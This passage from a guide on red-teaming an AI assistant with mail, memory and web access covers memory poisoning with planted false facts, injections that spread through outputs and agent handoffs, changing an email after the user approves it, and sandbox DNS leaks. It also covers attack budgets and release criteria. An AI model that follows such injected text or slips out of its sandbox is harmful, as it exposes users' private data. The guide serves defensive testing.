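3. **Observe.** In a new session, they ask for the accountant's number. In another, they ask the assistant to arrange a call with the accountant, to see whether it uses the number without being asked for it.
4. **Delete.** They remove the false number with the controls available to users, start another session and ask again.

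Even if the delete button works, the assistant may already have copied the number into a conversation summary, a draft or a contact list, and it might save the number again when it next reads one of them. LatticeFlow AI's version of the OWASP list includes a control against storing an agent's own output as trusted memory, along with snapshots that would let a vendor restore an earlier state, but it has no automated check for either.

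The testers should repeat the exercise with the false fact in a web page, a shared file and a tool's error message. They should also change the order of events, because some safeguards worked only if the agent used a connected app before it read its memory. They can move the test system's clock forward to see what happens weeks later without waiting. Each version needs about 20 runs, because a planted fact may get into memory only occasionally.

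### 6. Follow each approved output to its next use

The first agent's answer in OpenAI's duplicate-issue workflow passed the check, but the workflow still failed because that agent had also left a file for the second agent. For each of the assistant's outputs, the vendor can list who or what will use it and what a stranger's text could do if it got into that output.

| Output | Why a check might approve it | Next use | Possible harm |
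|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of a web page | Reading pages is allowed | The assistant saves it to memory | A stranger's claim returns as a fact |
| File in the sandbox | The sandbox has no network access | The mail tool attaches it | Private data leaves in an attachment |
| Email to a colleague | The user approved the text | The colleague's own assistant reads it | Hidden instructions spread |
| Error message | It only goes into a log | A support agent with account access reads it | The text influences what that agent does |

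To test the list, the team puts a harmless marker in each output and records where it later appears. If a marker appears somewhere that isn't on the list, the list is incomplete. LatticeFlow AI recommends digital signatures on messages between agents. These would prevent forgery, but they wouldn't stop an injection from spreading between agents, because an agent that has followed an injection still signs its messages correctly.

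The content may also change after someone approves it. Testers can change an email's recipient after a user approves it but before the assistant sends it, or serve a web page that changes between the assistant's first look and its click. Rashidi cites research in which attackers could exploit such changes in ten open-source browser agents. In another study he cites, a combination of defences reduced the share of runs with this kind of fault only from 12% to 8%. The harness should therefore check the recipient and text again as it sends the message.

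### 7. Give adaptive attackers a stated budget

Skilled attackers are more useful after the vendor has used cheaper tests to find and fix the obvious faults. The vendor bases their goals on the harms it fears, such as the assistant forwarding a private email or changing payment details. Before they start, it records how many attempts they may make, how long they have, and what they know about the assistant.

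Suppose the attackers have eight goals. For each one, they run 20 separate series of up to 100 attempts, revising the attack after each failure, so the whole test needs at most 16,000 attempts. If every series for a goal fails, the true success rate for a series of that length could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. Reducing this limit to 3% would take 100 series per goal and up to 80,000 attempts in total. A vendor with a limited budget might run 100 series for payment details and 20 for each goal that would do less harm.

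The report should give the number of goals reached, the success rate per series and per attempt, and the budget. It should also count harmful actions that the assistant disclosed to the user afterwards.

The people who built a defence shouldn't be the only ones attacking it. Rashidi found that in the papers proposing isolation and access controls, researchers tested the controls against attacks they had constructed themselves, and none used the bypasses that other studies had found in real products. A red team testing a list of forbidden commands can start with those bypasses. CAISI argues that security evaluations have to keep changing.

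### 8. Turn every fix into a test

Zenity Labs found that the DNS leak in Claude's sandbox had returned and that its original test still worked. A vendor should save the attack behind every fix and run it again in the live environment at each deployment. If an attack worked only some of the time, the vendor should run it several times.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov left replays of old vulnerabilities out of their comparison because a replay tests one specific exploit, not the whole class of fault. Meged, for example, found new ways to attack Claude Code Action while the old ones stayed blocked. Each fix should therefore lead to at least two tests: a replay of the original attack and a broader test of the security guarantee it broke. After a DNS leak, the broader test would try every known way out of the sandbox.

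Red-team tests have to run with each deployment, including any change to the model, standing instructions, tool descriptions or network settings. Some should also run every day, because another team can change a DNS resolver without deploying anything to the assistant.

Components from other suppliers need attention too. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that when vulnerabilities were disclosed in coordination with the developers, fixes to the underlying isolation software were typically available the same day, but products built on that software took from zero to more than 471 days to adopt newer versions. In one product, the default version for self-hosting customers had not changed for 399 days. The assistant's vendor can catch such delays by recording the version of every component and comparing it with the latest security fixes.

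### 9. Decide in advance what blocks a release

A vendor should write its release criteria before it sees the results, when nobody yet knows which team they will delay. Some possible criteria for the assistant are:

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| A marker leaves the sandbox by a forbidden route | No release |
| The scripted model sends an email without approval | No release |
| One user's data reaches another user | No release |
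| Outside text enters memory as a trusted fact | Release only with memory switched off |
| Attackers get the assistant to propose a harmful email, which the user must still approve | Release possible if the rate is below a limit set beforehand and someone accepts the risk |
| A test of a promise is inconclusive | Repeat the test or withdraw the promise |

The first three results concern rules that software can enforce every time, so one failure is enough to block a release. A limit of zero makes less sense for hijacked proposals because no vendor can yet guarantee that a model will resist every injection.

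The type of finding also affects who has to act. ZwillGen separates ordinary software vulnerabilities, unsafe model behaviour, faults in how parts work together, and design choices that affect security. An engineer can repair a vulnerable server, but a misleading approval prompt may need a new design, and a model that doesn't stop when it reaches a barrier may need more training. ZwillGen also preserves prompts, tool calls, logs and settings so that someone else can reproduce the finding. Eykholt and colleagues found that agent products did not always log the model's reasoning and the resulting actions, which makes this harder.

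The person who accepts a known risk should have authority over the release but should not lead the product team, whose launch date depends on the decision. The vendor should record that person's name, the evidence, the reason and an expiry date. When that date arrives, the vendor has to fix the fault or someone has to accept the risk again, because a temporary exception can otherwise easily become permanent.

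Users also need to know which risks the vendor accepted. The assistant's documentation might explain that hidden text in a web page can influence its suggestions, and that users should check the recipient and attachments before they approve an email. OpenAI's disclosure about its dots came close to this, but it was in a system card, which most users don't read. A warning on the screen where users connect their mailbox would reach more of them.

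The vendor should also test any mode that switches approvals off. The Pwn2Own contest excluded attacks that needed such a mode, which is reasonable for a contest about breaking security boundaries. But OWASP's cheat sheet says many developers run coding agents with automatic approval. If the assistant has a similar setting that many people use, tests with approvals on won't show how it behaves for them.

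### Cost, and what to do with one week

Ordinary engineers can do most of the early steps, which take little effort to repeat once automated. The times below are rough estimates for the assistant, assuming the testers have access to its code and infrastructure.

| Check | First run | Each repeat | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory and promises | 1 to 2 days | A few hours after a change | Someone from each team |
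| Egress from the sandbox | 1 day | Minutes | A network engineer |
| Permissions with a scripted model | 1 to 2 days | About an hour | A software engineer |
| Memory across sessions | 1 to 2 days | A few hours | A software engineer |
| Handoffs | 3 to 5 days | Partly automatic | Someone who knows the whole design |
| Adaptive attacks | 2 weeks or more | Days | Skilled attackers |

A vendor with only one week should spend Monday on the inventory and the promises, Tuesday on egress, Wednesday on permissions, and Thursday on memory. On Friday, the team should try attacks published against similar products, automate whatever it has built, and compare the results with the release criteria.

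This order leaves out the adaptive attackers that most people associate with red-teaming. Open network routes and missing permission checks come first because they make every successful injection more harmful, and the vendor can find them without inventing a clever injection. A week is also too short to show that the model resists skilled attackers. If the vendor has to release the assistant after that week, it should require approval for every outgoing email and leave memory off until the testers have finished.

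Vendors that already test these basics well would probably learn more by giving the week to an outsider with a fresh approach to testing handoffs.

### When the plan or the product changes

A written plan will go out of date. Like OWASP's list, a plan based on this year's failures responds to incidents that have already happened. Tests of promises, such as the promise that no marker leaves the sandbox, should stay useful longer than tests of particular attacks, though the program will need to try new routes out of the sandbox as researchers find them. The vendor can keep the plan current by adding every new outside report about similar products, including competitors' products.

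The assistant will also change after release, sometimes without its vendor doing anything, because it may use outside tools that their owners can alter. Rashidi cites a study of 1,899 open-source servers that supply tools to agents, in which 5.5% showed signs of tool poisoning, meaning malicious instructions in a tool's description. Testing the tools once before release won't protect users if a description changes later. The harness can store a fingerprint of each approved description and block the tool when it changes, but it can't do this for web pages and emails, which are new every time. Monitoring and outside reports after release have to cover some of what the tests can't.

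A more cynical objection is that red-teaming can be done for show. A vendor can choose a narrow scope, hire agreeable testers and report that they found nothing. Publishing the criteria, the budget and the failed tests would make this harder, as would letting an outside tester choose some of the targets. A customer can also ask which release the red team has delayed or changed. If the vendor can't name one, either the red team has little influence or the products are unusually good. Even with these measures, a determined vendor could conceal an embarrassing test.

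### Limiting the agent instead of testing it

The most serious objection to red-teaming is that it may be the wrong priority. If an assistant can't contact unfamiliar servers after it reads private mail, many prompt injections can't be used to steal data, including ones no tester has thought of. An engineer might remove that ability in a few days, while measuring how often attackers can misuse it could take months.

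Research on such limits is encouraging. Rashidi describes a system that checks each tool call against a policy before the harness runs it. With a strict policy, the attack success rate fell from 74.6% to 0%, although this assumes that attackers can't compromise the system itself. Another design gives an agent permission for one part of a task and withdraws it as soon as that part is done. For example, the assistant could have access to the mailbox while it looks for an invoice, but not when it later browses the web.

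These limits make the assistant less useful. If it can't open links after reading mail, it can't check a website that a friend has just recommended. Softer controls avoid some of this loss but are sometimes wrong. One that compares an agent's actions with its normal behaviour stopped 94.3% of otherwise successful injections in tests and let 95.1% of legitimate runs through. At that rate, if someone gives the assistant 40 legitimate tasks a day, the control would wrongly interrupt about two of them, and the user might soon switch it off.

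Limits can also fail. Gemini CLI did not enforce its list of permitted commands, and AgentCore's sandbox allowed outbound lookups. Rashidi points out that all the mechanisms he reviewed depend on a correctly written policy. He also found that nobody had compared isolation with access control on a shared benchmark, so a vendor can't yet look up which would protect the assistant better.

Eykholt and colleagues would rather give developers ready-made, hardened sandboxes than expect every developer to become a security expert. That would help, but a vendor would still have to test the sandbox it chose. Andronchik and Lokhmakov checked 14 operating-system features and escape routes associated with past attacks, and found that programs could reach between 5 and 12 of them, depending on the product. Being able to reach one doesn't mean an attack will succeed, but the range is wide for products with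 the same purpose.

The vendor should put the assistant's limits in place first and then test them. A strict limit is much easier to test than a model's judgement. An engineer can run the same program at every deployment to check that the sandbox can't reach an outside server, and get a clear answer. Checking that the model will never try to reach one would mean repeatedly paying skilled attackers, and the vendor would still have only an estimate. The attackers' time is better spent testing the abilities the assistant needs, such as reading strangers' email and drafting replies.
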